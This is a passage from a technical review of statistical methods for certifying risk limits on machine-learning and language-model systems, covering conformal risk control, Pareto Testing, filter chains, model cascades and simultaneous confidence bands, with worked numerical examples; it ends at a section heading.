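With both procedures, the operator has probability 1 − δ of drawing a calibration set that leads to a threshold within the risk limit. That threshold then stays within the limit as long as cases come from the same distribution. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a weaker guarantee that allows more coverage. It bounds the average risk over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn and the next case to arrive.

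The rule is short. For joint risk, with E(τ) errors among n calibration cases, the operator takes the lowest threshold that satisfies

```
(E(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α
```

The added 1 counts the next case as an error before its outcome is known. With 300 calibration cases and α = 5%, the rule allows up to 14 errors, while the exact test at δ = 10% allows up to 9.

The paper's experiment on images of polyps, growths in the gut, illustrates the difference. The researchers set a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels the system missed and repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits of the data. The average was 9.87%, within the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. With that much spread, a large minority of the splits must have gone over 10%, although some of the spread comes from the limited number of images used for checking. A guarantee on the average may be enough for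 a company that calibrates separately at hundreds of sites, but the 1 − δ guarantee is a better fit for a hospital that calibrates once.

Conformal risk control also requires that no case's loss rise as the setting becomes more cautious. Joint risk meets this condition, but selective risk doesn't, as the ten-answer example showed. The paper proves that without this condition the true average loss can be close to the maximum possible loss, whatever limit is set. It suggests replacing each case's loss with the highest value it takes at the current or any more cautious setting. For selective risk, that change leads the operator to defer every case.

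Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, handles selective risk another way. He gives each case a loss of 1 if the system accepts it and is wrong, 0 if it accepts it and is right, and α if it defers. The average of these losses is at most α exactly when selective risk is. He then studies the naive rule from the start of this section, the lowest threshold whose measured risk is within the limit, and shows that its average risk exceeds α by at most

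```
2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K] / (n + 1)
```

Here K is the largest number of places the chosen threshold can move in the confidence ranking when one calibration case is removed. If K averages 5 with 1,000 cases and α = 5%, the average risk is at most about 5.95%. K is small when the measured risk crosses the limit cleanly and large when it stays close to it. So the naive rule can control risk reasonably well on average when the scores rank well, but it gives a single operator no assurance about their own threshold.

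The same difficulty arises with agents. In *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), the setting changes which actions an agent is likely to take, and a more cautious setting does not necessarily lower the expected loss.

### When no threshold can be certified

An operator may do all this and find that no threshold passes. Kotte works out when that is to be expected. Suppose a system would get a share μ of all cases wrong, and it defers a share d of them. At best, every deferred case is one it would have got wrong, and the accepted cases contain errors at the rate α. Then μ ≤ d + α(1 − d), which gives

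```
d ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)
```

A model's average loss sets a minimum share of cases that it must defer to meet a risk limit, however good its confidence scores are. On a task of finding names in news text, the largest model that Kotte tested had an average loss of 24%, so it must defer at least 15.6% of cases to meet a 10% limit. A much smaller model had an average loss of 42% and would have to defer at least 35.6%.

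Kotte tried to certify six open models on eight data sets, using up to six confidence scores and limits from 5% to 20%, for a total of 716 combinations. Although the paper's title refers to conformal risk control, its guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ, using fixed-sequence testing and δ = 10%. The simplest of three statistical bounds certified 51 combinations, and the most powerful certified 80, or 11%. Of those 80, 72 came from the 88 combinations where the loss varied little from case to case. This happened when models extracted fields from structured records, with an average loss of only 3%. On one set of open-ended questions, where the models were wrong 80% of the time, no combination was certified even at the 20% limit.

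None of the certified combinations exceeded its limit on the test data in the main run. Most were easy, so this is weak evidence about thresholds close to the limit. When Kotte raised the limit to 40%, the best bound still certified only 28% of the combinations for name finding and 13% for question answering. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and have between 3 and 72 billion parameters. Stronger models make fewer mistakes and have a lower floor. In one family of models, the average loss fell from 49% at 3 billion parameters to 36% at 14 billion.

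Learn then Test returns an empty set in such cases. Defenders of fixed limits can fairly call this useful, since the alternative is to run a system that hasn't been shown to meet its limit. The formula also helps the operator decide what to do next. If the floor is high, the operator needs a better model or a looser limit. If the floor is low and the test still fails, the problem is the ranking or the number of labelled cases.

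*When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) applied the 2017 algorithm to a system that identifies molecules from mass spectra, which record the masses of a molecule's fragments. For each spectrum, the system ranks up to 256 candidate molecules. The true molecule was missing from its top 20 about 52% of the time. With a limit of 50% on this error rate and δ = 0.1%, the algorithm kept up to 87% of spectra, against a ceiling of about 95% from Kotte's formula. When only the top candidate counted, the system was wrong 87% of the time, so the same limit would force it to defer at least 74% of spectra, and the algorithm could certify only a small subset.

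The measured risk on the held-out half of the spectra stayed below the limit at every tested point. But the 17,556 test spectra come from only 2,998 molecules, and the binomial bound treats every spectrum as an independent case, so the real uncertainty about a new molecule is larger than the bound indicates.

### Choosing the limit

Why 5% and not 6%? Nothing in the statistics answers that, and a limit chosen blind can land in an awkward place on the curve. Geifman and El-Yaniv's ImageNet results for ResNet-50 show how uneven the exchange can be:

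| Risk limit | Coverage on test photographs |
|---|---|
| 1% | 38.1% |
| 2% | 59.4% |
| 3% | 71.0% |
| 4% | 81.6% |
| 5% | 88.5% |
| 6% | 92.3% |
| 7% | 94.8% |

Raising the risk limit from 1% to 2% adds 21 points of coverage, while raising it from 6% to 7% adds 2.5. Someone who fixed the limit at 1% without seeing this might regret it, and someone who fixed it at 7% would be accepting more errors for little extra coverage.

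A risk limit fixed in advance is arbitrary, but it is at least stated openly, so a regulator or a patient can object to it. An operator can also look at a risk-coverage curve from separate data before choosing the limit. The guarantee doesn't cover trying seven limits on the same calibration set and keeping the most attractive one, unless the test corrects for the repeated tries, as simultaneous confidence bands do. Geifman and El-Yaniv tried six or seven limits for each table and mention that they left out the correction. I think the charge of arbitrariness is right for limits chosen without seeing a curve, but much weaker for a limit chosen from a pilot curve and then tested on fresh cases.

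### When the cases change

All these guarantees depend on future cases resembling the calibration set. Jürgens and colleagues note that this could fail in their setting, because the benchmark's candidate lists always include the true molecule and a real chemical database may not.

Kotte measured how often certified thresholds fail when the data change. In one test, he calibrated on the earlier part of a data set and ran the system on the later part, and the risk exceeded the certified limit in 15 of 25 combinations. In another, he calibrated on one data set and ran the system on a different one, and the risk exceeded a 10% limit in 14 of 16 transfers. The models' average loss on the new data was between 40% and 84%, so even the minimum deferral needed to meet the limit was high, and the threshold set on the old data did not account for this.

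A monitor that updates its evidence after every case, and accepts a case only when it can certify the limit, had no violations in the same 16 transfers. On data where the limit was achievable, it accepted 65% to 97% of cases. But it needs the correct answer for every case, including those the system deferred. Kotte proves that if answers come back only for accepted cases, an arbitrary change in the data can defeat any method that ever accepts a case. An operator could get the missing answers by recording people's decisions on the deferred cases, if those decisions are right.

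## Certifying several risks at once with Pareto Testing

Most systems have more than one setting and can fail in more than one way. A bank's customer-service assistant might have one threshold for answering alone and another for opening an account record. The bank wants few wrong answers, almost no leaks of customer data, and little work left over for its clerks. Certifying the assistant only against a limit on wrong answers gives the bank no guarantee about leaks.

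Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, give an example from mobile networks. A base station schedules data packets using four adjustable weights. The average delay had to be at most 10 milliseconds for one class of users and at most 12 for another. When they certified settings against the first limit alone, the chosen setting broke the second limit in 83% of 100 runs. When they certified against the second alone, it broke the first in 87%. Some settings met both limits, but each procedure tested only one.

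Having several settings causes a separate problem, because even three thresholds with about 20 values each give thousands of combinations to test. With 6,480 combinations, the size of a grid discussed below, the Bonferroni correction tests each one at the 0.0015% level to keep δ at 10%. At that level, a combination that accepts 300 calibration cases can have at most one error and still pass a 5% risk limit, compared with nine for a single threshold fixed in advance. A combination with a true risk of 2%, well inside the limit, would pass less than 2% of the time.

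Fixed-sequence testing avoids this division of δ, but it needs a good order. The usual order, from cautious to permissive, is unclear with several thresholds, because nobody can say in advance whether a strict answering threshold with loose account access is safer than the reverse. *Uncertainty Quantification and Risk Control for Multiple Sound Source Localization* (2026) describes the same difficulty for a system that locates several sounds at once. It gets harder to find an order that puts the promising settings first as the grid becomes larger and less structured.

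### Learning the order from half of the data

Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, solved this by learning the order from data and then testing on different data. The operator first lists the candidate settings, the risks to control with a limit for each, the tolerance δ, and the "free" objectives, which have no limit but should be as good as possible. For the bank, the controlled risks are wrong answers and leaks, and the free objective is the share of cases that go to a clerk. The procedure then has five steps:

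1. Split the calibration set at random into two parts.
2. On the first part, measure every risk and every free objective for the candidate settings, and keep only the settings on the Pareto front.
3. For each setting on the front, compute a p-value for each controlled risk, still on the first part, and take the largest. Sort the settings from the smallest of these combined p-values to the largest.
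4. On the second part, compute the combined p-values again. Test the settings in the order from step 3, each at the full δ, and stop at the first one that fails.
5. Among the settings that passed, choose the one with the best free objective.

Keeping only the Pareto front avoids wasting tests on dominated settings. Sorting by p-value then puts the settings most likely to pass first, before a failure can end the sequence. P-values also put different risks on one scale. An error rate of 3% against a limit of 5% is hard to compare with a leak rate of 0.4% against a limit of 0.5%, but both p-values measure how strong the evidence is that the setting keeps the risk within its limit.

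The front and the order both come from a sample, so both can be wrong. If sampling error in the first part of the data leaves a good setting off the front or puts it too late in the sequence, the operator ends up with more referrals than necessary, but the settings that pass are still valid.

Step 2 doesn't require measuring every setting in a very large grid. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues also tried a standard optimization program that proposes promising settings one at a time. On a news-classification task, it gave reasonable results after 50 settings and better ones after more. The full grid did better at some limits but required many more evaluations.

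### Why the largest p-value is enough

An operator with two limits doesn't need to divide δ between them. Suppose a setting breaks the limit on leaks. The procedure certifies it by mistake only if all the setting's p-values are at or below δ, including the one for leaks. By the definition of a p-value, the one for leaks is that low with probability at most δ. Requiring the other p-values to be low too can't increase the probability of a mistake. The same argument works whichever limit the setting breaks, and it doesn't require the risks to be independent.

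Fixed-sequence testing carries this protection over to the whole sequence, so with probability at least 1 − δ every certified setting respects every limit.

Farzaneh and Simeone note that using the largest p-value can be conservative. If a setting's two risks are just above their limits and the tests are independent, it passes both with probability of about 1% at δ = 10%, far below the 10% the operator accepts. Adding limits also makes it harder for good settings to pass. A setting that passes each of two independent tests 80% of the time passes both only 64% of the time.

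The guarantee also depends on splitting the data. Suppose 20 settings all have a true risk just above the limit. If the operator sorted them by p-value and tested them on the same data, the first one tested would always be the luckiest. If their results were independent, there would be an 88% chance that at least one had a p-value of 10% or less. Sorting on separate data removes this advantage, because a setting's luck in the sorting data doesn't affect its result in the testing data.

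Pareto Testing leaves fewer cases for the test, so the measured risk must be lower to pass. With 600 accepted cases and a 5% limit, a single test at δ = 10% allows at most 22 errors, a measured risk of 3.7%. With 300 cases, it allows at most nine errors, or 3.0%.

### Five settings of one assistant

Suppose the first half of the bank's data leaves five settings on the front and puts them in the order A to E. The second half gives the following p-values, with δ = 10%:

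| Setting, in testing order | p-value for wrong answers | p-value for leaks | Combined p-value | Cases referred to a clerk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 30% | certified |
| B | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 26% | certified |
| C | 0.04 | 0.003 | 0.04 | 21% | certified |
| D | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 15% | fails, testing stops |
| E | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 17% | never tested |

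A, B and C pass. The evidence for D is good on wrong answers but not on leaks, so D fails and testing stops. The bank chooses C, which has the fewest referrals of the three certified settings.

E has a combined p-value below 10%, and it would have cut referrals from 21% to 17%. But the bank can't use it, because D came earlier in the testing order set on the first half of the data, and D failed. The guarantee relies on stopping at the first failure.

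The Bonferroni correction would test each of the five settings at 2%. It would certify only A and B, so the bank would have to refer 26% of cases. The difference between the two methods is modest with five settings, but with thousands of candidates Bonferroni would probably not certify anything useful.

Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues suggest an optional extra step that would remove E before testing. E is on the front only because it leaks less than D. D has a lower combined p-value on the first half and, if the referral rates there were similar, fewer referrals, so testing E after D has passed could never improve the bank's choice. In general, the step prevents superfluous settings from failing and ending a sequence early. It would not have helped here, because D was the setting that failed.

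### The experiments of 2022

In their 2022 experiments, Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues reduced the computation used by BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, on five text tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether two questions mean the same thing. They did this in three ways, each with its own threshold. The model could drop unimportant words from the text, stop before the last of its 12 layers when it was already confident, and leave out some of its attention heads, the components that relate words to one another. Combining 20 word thresholds, 18 stopping thresholds and 18 head thresholds gives the 6,480 settings.

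"Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing" limits the loss of accuracy compared with the full model and minimizes running cost. It compares Pareto Testing with methods that have no valid guarantee, such as choosing the cheapest setting whose measured loss is under the limit, and with methods that have the same guarantee but search differently. One of the latter, "split fixed-sequence testing" from Learn then Test, also learns an order on one part of the data, but it uses only p-values and ignores cost. Another, a graph method, passes the error allowance from each certified setting to its neighbours on the grid.

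The methods without a guarantee broke the limit more often than the permitted 10% of the time. The methods with one stayed within it, and Pareto Testing had the lowest cost among them at every limit and on every task. The table gives the speed-up in arithmetic operations when the model could lose up to five points of accuracy. (These results average only ten random splits of the data.)

| Method | News topics | Film reviews | Question and answer pairs | Duplicate questions |
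|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split fixed-sequence testing | 2.38× | 1.99× | 1.50× | 2.15× |
| Graph method | 2.89× | 4.45× | 1.59× | 2.16× |
| Pareto Testing | 3.00× | 4.82× | 1.59× | 2.18× |

On film reviews, Pareto Testing made the model more than twice as fast as split testing did. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues explain that many settings have nearly the same accuracy but use very different amounts of compute, and ordering them by p-value alone doesn't separate them. The methods nearly tied on the last two tasks, and also when the researchers instead limited compute and minimized the loss of accuracy. So the benefit depends heavily on the shape of the Pareto front.

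Another experiment limited the average loss of accuracy and also capped the loss in the worst-affected class of answers at 15%. When the limit on the average was strict, it determined which settings passed. At looser limits on the average, the worst-class limit determined this instead, and the average loss stayed well below its own limit. An operator can tell which limit is binding by checking which has the largest p-value.

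The selective-prediction variant is the most relevant to risk and coverage. It let the model abstain when its confidence fell below a fourth threshold. The researchers limited the accuracy loss among answered questions to 5% and set no limit on computation or the abstention rate. To control a loss among answered questions only, they gave each abstention a loss equal to the limit, as Angelopoulos later did for selective risk. On news topics, Pareto Testing certified a more varied set of settings than split testing did, with better combinations of computation and coverage. The results are old and the model is tiny by today's standards, but the statistical procedure carries over to newer systems because it makes no assumption about the model.

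### Mixing certified settings

With two free objectives, the procedure usually returns several settings, and an operator may want a trade-off that falls between them. The system can then pick one of the certified settings at random for each new case, with probabilities the operator has chosen. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues prove that any such random mixture is also valid.

The risk of a mixture is the weighted average of the risks of its parts, so it can't exceed the largest of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, all certified settings respect all limits at the same time. Whenever they do, every mixture of them does too, so the operator can choose the mixing probabilities after seeing the results without another test.

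If the bank's clerks can handle 23% of cases, it can use setting C for 60% of cases and setting B for 40%, which gives a referral rate of 0.6 × 21% + 0.4 × 26% = 23%. The operator can also replace a certified setting with a mixture of two others if some weighted average of those two is better on every free objective.

A mixture can't reduce referrals below 21%, because that would require sometimes using a setting that has not passed. The choice between settings also has to be random. If the bank used C in the evening and B during the day, the guarantee would no longer apply, since evening customers may ask harder questions than the calibration cases. But with a random choice, two customers with the same question may get different treatment for no reason the bank could explain to them.

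### What the certificate leaves out

The guarantee does not cover the free objectives. The 21% referral rate in the example is an estimate from the 1,000 cases in the second half of the data, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points either way. It may also be slightly too low, because it is the lowest of three measured rates. The bank can easily get a better estimate by counting referrals on thousands of unlabelled cases. This is harder for a free objective such as helpfulness, which someone has to judge case by case. An operator who needs a guarantee for an objective can turn it into a controlled risk, as Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues did in one experiment by capping the abstention rate at 10%. Each setting then has to pass an additional test.

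The guarantee also applies to one set of limits at a time. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues write that repeating the test at different values of α gives a "calibrated Pareto frontier". They do not prove that all points on the frontier are valid together, although each is valid on its own. With eight limits at δ = 10% each, the probability that at least one result is wrong could in principle be as high as 80%. Picking the most attractive limit from the frontier therefore needs the same kind of correction as trying several limits on a single threshold.

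The main practical weakness remains a poor testing order. When the first part of the data is small, its p-values are noisy, and a setting that fails by chance near the front of the queue can end the testing. Farzaneh and Simeone describe a successor, reliability graph-based Pareto Testing, which also uses prior knowledge, such as that longer and more detailed prompts generally make a language model more reliable. The method encodes this knowledge as a graph whose arrows connect the settings.

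### Filters with a fixed order of priority

Limiting the tests to the Pareto front helps only if the front is much smaller than the grid. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies a common design in which the front is not much smaller. A language model's answer passes through a series of filters in order of priority, and the first filter whose score exceeds its threshold decides what happens. For example, one filter might trigger a refusal if the text looks unsafe, and the next might add a warning if the model seems unsure.

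Each filter has a budget for the average cost of its own interventions, such as the annoyance caused by refusals. Loosening the first filter makes it refuse less often, but more answers reach the second filter, which then intervenes more often. Every change improves one objective and worsens another, so every combination of thresholds is on the Pareto front. Joshi and colleagues conclude that Pareto Testing is no better than Learn then Test on the full grid in this case.

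The fixed order allows a more direct method. MultiRisk sets the thresholds one at a time, starting with the first filter, and makes each as strict as its budget allows. Suppose there are 1,000 calibration answers, every refusal counts as 1, and the first filter has a budget of 5%. Conformal risk control requires (refusals + 1) / 1,001 to be at most 5%, so the first filter may refuse the 49 answers with the highest scores. If the second filter has a budget of 3%, it may refuse 29 of the remaining 951 answers. When the weight of a refusal varies from answer to answer, uncertainty in the first threshold affects the second, and MultiRisk compensates by using slightly smaller budgets. It doesn't search a grid, so it needs no correction for thousands of tests.

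As in conformal risk control, the procedure guarantees only that the expected cost at each filter is within its budget. Joshi and colleagues also show that, under some further conditions, it uses almost the whole budget. The bound on the unused part gets looser with each additional filter. For three filters with costs between 0.5 and 1 and n calibration cases, the bound is 1.5/(n + 1) at the first filter and 17.5/(n + 1) at the third, or 0.3 and 3.5 percentage points when n is 500.

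The MultiRisk experiments used 500 calibration and 500 test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety-training data set, and averaged the results over ten random splits. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote the answers. One filter scored violent crime, weapons and self-harm, another scored non-violent crime, defamation and privacy, and a third measured the model's uncertainty. Each filter replaced the answers it blocked with a short refusal. MultiRisk kept the risk at each filter close to its limit, and the answers that got through had lower total unhelpfulness than with Learn then Test. A simpler version without the statistical corrections did about equally well. The corrections matter more with small samples, and the paper includes an example in which the simpler version's risk is arbitrarily large.

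This comparison doesn't show how Pareto Testing would have done, because the Learn then Test baseline used the Bonferroni correction, the weakest choice for a large grid. Even if every setting is on the front, Pareto Testing would sort the settings and test them in sequence, which could certify considerably more of them.

A more serious limitation for safety is that the budgets limit refusals, not the harm in the answers that pass. In the invented example above, the two filters refuse 78 of the 1,000 answers. If 200 answers were harmful, at least 122 would get through, and the filters would still meet every budget. If only 10 were harmful, the filters would still refuse about 78 answers, because the method uses up the budget. An operator who wants to limit harm has to treat harmful answers that pass as a controlled risk, which removes the simple structure that MultiRisk relies on. Pareto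 Testing can handle such a risk, as long as the operator has calibration answers with reliable labels for harm.

### Cascades of models

In a cascade, a small model answers a question if its confidence is high enough and otherwise passes the question to a larger model. Each stage has its own confidence threshold. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that at most one stage accepts each question. The stages' joint risks therefore add up to the system's joint risk, so a limit for the system can be divided into a limit for each stage. Selective risks don't add up this way, because each has a different denominator.

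The method first uses one set of questions to find thresholds under several rules for dividing the overall limit among the stages. A second set selects the candidate with the lowest cost per unit of accuracy. Each stage then has its own certification set, and it passes if (errors + 1) / (cases + 1) is within its share of the limit. If any stage fails, the operator uses a fallback chosen in advance instead of the cascade.

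The experiment used three models with 3, 9 and 14 billion parameters and an overall limit of 45%. The winning rule divided this limit into 26.3 points for the small model, 13.2 for the middle one and 5.5 for the large one. All stages passed on all three test sets: MMLU (exam questions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues). The table compares the result with a cascade that has only one overall limit and with the middle model answering everything. Costs are relative to a simple routing method.

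| Test set | Limit for each stage | One overall limit | Middle model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 83.3% right, cost 1.29 | 82.0% right, cost 1.20 | 85.0% right, cost 1.10 |
| GSM8K | 75.3% right, cost 1.11 | 74.7% right, cost 1.12 | 86.7% right, cost 1.05 |
| HellaSwag | 65.0% right, cost 1.11 | 63.0% right, cost 1.59 | 69.3% right, cost 1.07 |

Compared with one overall limit, the separate limits gave two to six more right answers out of 300, which could easily be chance. The cost saving on HellaSwag is large, but the middle model alone was cheaper and more accurate than either cascade on every test set, so both certified cascades are off the Pareto front. Certification shows that a setting stays within its limits, but the setting can still be a poor choice, especially when the limit is as loose as 45%. On MMLU, even the smallest model got only 25% of the questions wrong when answering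 all of them.

At stricter limits, the separate checks began to fail. The lowest limits that passed were 35% on MMLU, 30% on GSM8K and 40% on HellaSwag. On GSM8K with a limit of 25%, the three stages' measured risks, each with the added error, came to only 18.2%, so a single check on the whole cascade would very likely have passed. The cascade was rejected because the large model made 11 errors on its 384 certification questions, one more than its share of the limit allowed. But separate limits let the operator see which stage failed and therefore which threshold to change.

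The results on MMLU at an overall limit of 30% show why certification needs fresh data. The thresholds had met every stage's limit on the 255 questions used to find them. On the certification questions, the small model's joint risk was 35% against a limit of 18%, and the middle model's was 21% against a limit of 8%. Luck in the search probably explains part of this gap. The certification questions may also have been harder than the test questions, since the small model alone got only 25% of the test questions wrong.

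The guarantee also limits only the average risk of the whole procedure, and the risk counts as zero whenever certification fails. In principle, a cascade with twice the permitted risk could therefore pass half the time. With hundreds of certification questions, such a cascade would pass very rarely, but a certificate still isn't a 1 − δ guarantee for the particular cascade that passed. Fallback answers count as zero risk too, even when they are wrong. This made little difference in the experiment, where only 3 of the 300 GSM8K questions, and none in the other two sets, went through all three stages to the fallback.

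Sun and colleagues report the results at a 45% limit because both certified methods passed on all three test sets at that limit. They acknowledge that their guarantee applies only to a limit fixed before certification, not one chosen afterwards from the results. An operator who wants to see how risk and cost change across limits before choosing one needs a guarantee that holds for all those limits at once.

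## Choosing after seeing the curve, with simultaneous confidence bands

A simultaneous confidence band is a set of bounds that hold for every point of a curve at once, with a stated probability. It lets an operator look at the whole trade-off between risk and coverage, pick any threshold for any reason, and still quote a valid upper bound on the risk there, without having to set a risk limit first.

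The best argument for choosing an operating point after seeing the curve is that people rarely know what risk they will accept until they see how much coverage it gives them. Geifman and El-Yaniv's ImageNet results showed that the coverage gained from one extra point of risk can vary greatly, and a hospital can't know whether the extra risk is worthwhile before it sees its own curve. In a similar case, *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (Sarkar and Kuchibhotla, 2023) describes an analyst who builds a yes-or-no classifier that returns a set of answers, which should contain the right one 95% of the time. Most of the sets turn out to contain both "yes" and "no", so they are correct but useless. The analyst would now prefer 80%, but the usual guarantee covers only a level chosen before seeing the results.

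Nguyen, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction*, add that practitioners tend to choose thresholds by looking at plots and thinking about the problem, a process that is hard to write as a formula. So they want a guarantee that covers every threshold an analyst might choose, not just those chosen by one selection rule. Such a guarantee also suits a classifier that runs at several sensitivity levels, as can happen in medical diagnostics.

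An operator who sees the curve before setting a risk limit can talk themselves into a looser one. Fixing the limit in advance protects against this, whereas a confidence band only ensures that the operator knows roughly how much risk they are accepting.

### What goes wrong with one bound at a time

A pointwise bound holds for a single threshold fixed before seeing the calibration data. At δ = 10%, each bound has up to a 10% chance of being too low, and searching for an attractive threshold favours those whose bounds are too low. Connecting the pointwise bounds at every threshold therefore doesn't produce a simultaneous confidence band, even though the result looks like one.

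Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect on MS-COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, by training a network to list which of 80 kinds of object appear in each photograph. A more permissive threshold makes the network list more objects, so it misses fewer but adds more that aren't there. For each run, they drew 300 or 500 labelled photographs and chose the threshold with the lowest sum of the two error rates. They quoted an upper bound on the miss rate at that threshold, using a tight pointwise method with δ = 10%, and checked it against a large held-out set. Over 20,000 runs, the true miss rate exceeded the quoted bound 14% of the time with both sample sizes.

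Sesia and Svetnik (2025), in *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon*, found a larger effect. They selected lung-cancer patients who were unlikely to suffer an adverse event within a few months, for example so that a trial of gentler treatment could enrol them. The event rate among the selected patients is a selective risk, and the share of patients selected is the coverage. They limited the event rate to 10% and tried 200 thresholds on 1,000 calibration patients, simulating outcomes from real patient records so that they knew the true risk. At the three-month horizon, taking the most permissive threshold whose pointwise bound was below 10% broke the limit about 19% of the time, though they had allowed only a 10% chance of breaking it. The 19% is a rough estimate from 100 simulated data sets.

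In the worst case, searching 200 thresholds could make it nearly certain that the chosen one breaks the risk limit. Here the probability rose only from 10% to 19%, because neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same cases and their bounds tend to fail together. An operator who can accept 19% might not use a band. But trying several confidence scores, or choosing again every month, moves the actual probability further from the stated one each time, and nobody keeps count of these extra searches.

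### A band for the whole curve

The standard tool is the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which bounds the largest gap between a measured cumulative curve and the true one. Joint risk is a curve of this kind. Each case adds 1 to the error count once the threshold falls far enough to let the system handle it wrongly, and it stays counted from then on. Let R(τ) be the true joint risk and R̂(τ) the measured one. With n calibration cases, and δ no larger than ½, the inequality gives

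```
P( R(τ) ≤ R̂(τ) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )  for every τ ) ≥ 1 − δ
```

For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the added width is 3.4 percentage points at every threshold. A band can cover infinitely many thresholds because the curve moves in only one direction. If the bound holds with some room to spare at a few well-spaced thresholds, the true curve can't rise far above it in between.

Nguyen and colleagues extended the inequality to any loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the setting becomes more cautious. The share of objects missed in a photograph is such a loss, and it can fall in several steps, not just one. The price is an extra factor of e, about 2.718, inside the logarithm:

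```
added width = √( ln(e/δ) / (2n) )
```

With 1,000 cases and δ = 0.1, the band's width is 0.041, compared with 0.034 for Hoeffding's inequality at one fixed point. Narrowing the band to 0.034 takes about 43% more cases. For right-or-wrong losses, the factor of e is unnecessary, so the band is as narrow as the bound for one fixed point.

The band covers the whole curve and is no wider than the bound Hoeffding's inequality gives for a single threshold, but that bound is itself loose when errors are rare. Suppose the measured joint risk is 5% on 1,000 cases. The band puts the upper bound at 8.4%, while an exact binomial bound for one threshold fixed in advance puts it at about 6.0%. The band is looser because it has the same width everywhere, so it must be wide enough for the part of the curve where the measurements are noisiest, near a risk of 50%, which few operators care about.

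### Bands from resampling

Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the width from the data with a bootstrap, a method that imitates the luck of the draw by sampling repeatedly from the calibration set. Their procedure, risk resampling, works like this:

1. Draw n cases at random from the calibration set, allowing repeats, and calculate the risk curve for this resample.
2. Find the largest amount by which the original measured curve lies above the resampled one at any threshold.
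3. Repeat this many times (they used 1,000 resamples).
4. Take the value that only a share δ of these largest gaps exceed, and add it to the measured curve at every threshold.

The gap between the original and resampled curves estimates the gap between the true and measured curves. If the losses vary little, the gaps are small and the band is narrow. For a system that gets 10% of all cases wrong, such a band on joint risk with 1,000 cases adds about 1.6 percentage points, by a large-sample calculation, instead of 3.4.

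The second version, restricted risk resampling, narrows the band further by covering only the thresholds an operator would consider. The operator names a loose ceiling r in advance, such as a 10% miss rate, and the band covers only thresholds whose measured risk is at or below r. That set depends on the sample, and a band that ignores this can fail. The procedure therefore first uses a small part of δ to build a band over the whole curve. If that band is 3 percentage points wide, the procedure adds twice that to the ceiling and bootstraps the largest gap over all thresholds with measured risk up to 16%. With high probability this wider set contains every threshold whose true risk is below 10%, so the result is valid for the original set.

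In the photograph experiment, Nguyen and colleagues split δ into 1% for the first step and 9% for the second, and the restricted band's guarantee held. With 500 photographs, the band was on average only about one point higher than the pointwise bound that had failed. The operator does have to set the ceiling r in advance, but can make it loose and still choose freely below it.

The bootstrap bands have only an asymptotic guarantee, which does not strictly apply to 300 cases. They did work at moderate sample sizes in the simulations. The DKW band has a guarantee at any sample size but was extremely conservative in the same simulations.

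The same tools cover curves used in other fields. An ROC curve plots the detection rate, which is one minus the miss rate, against the false-alarm rate. Both rates move in one direction as the threshold moves, so two bands with δ/2 each put a valid box around every point. Precision, the share of listed objects that are really there, is harder to bound because it can both rise and fall as the threshold moves. Nguyen and colleagues replace each photograph's error with its highest error at the current or any more cautious threshold, as in conformal risk control. This works well only if the original curve already moves almost entirely in one direction. They suggest averaging small batches of cases first, because batch averages fluctuate less than single cases, so the replacement overstates the risk less.

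### Why selective risk is harder

The DKW inequality doesn't apply to selective risk, because selective risk divides by the number of accepted cases, which changes with the threshold, and can fall as coverage rises, as it did in the ten-answer example. Nguyen and colleagues propose separate bands for its two parts, joint risk and coverage, since each moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. The operator divides the upper bound for joint risk by the lower bound for coverage to get an upper bound on selective risk.

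Suppose coverage is 20% and joint risk is 1%, so the estimated selective risk is 5%. With δ = 0.1 split equally between the two bounds, each has a width of √(ln(1/0.05)/(2n)). For 1,000 cases that is 3.9 points:

```
upper bound = (1% + 3.9%) / (20% − 3.9%) = 4.9% / 16.1% ≈ 30%
```

With 10,000 cases, the width is 1.2 points and the upper bound is about 12%. With 1,000 cases, most of the increase in the bound comes from the numerator, where a width of 3.9 points is added to a measured joint risk of only 1%. At 80% coverage and the same selective risk of 5%, the upper bound for 1,000 cases is about 10%, because the width is small compared with the coverage.

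Some loss of precision at low coverage is unavoidable, since only accepted cases can be used to estimate selective risk. *Knowing When Not to Answer* makes the same point for a single fixed threshold, where the error of the estimate depends on the number of accepted cases. With 200 accepted cases, its formula gives a margin of about 8.7 points either way at 90% confidence. Because of this imprecision, the paper concentrates on moderate coverages. But a bound of 30% on an estimate of 5% is much looser than the small sample requires.

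### Bounds for a short list of thresholds

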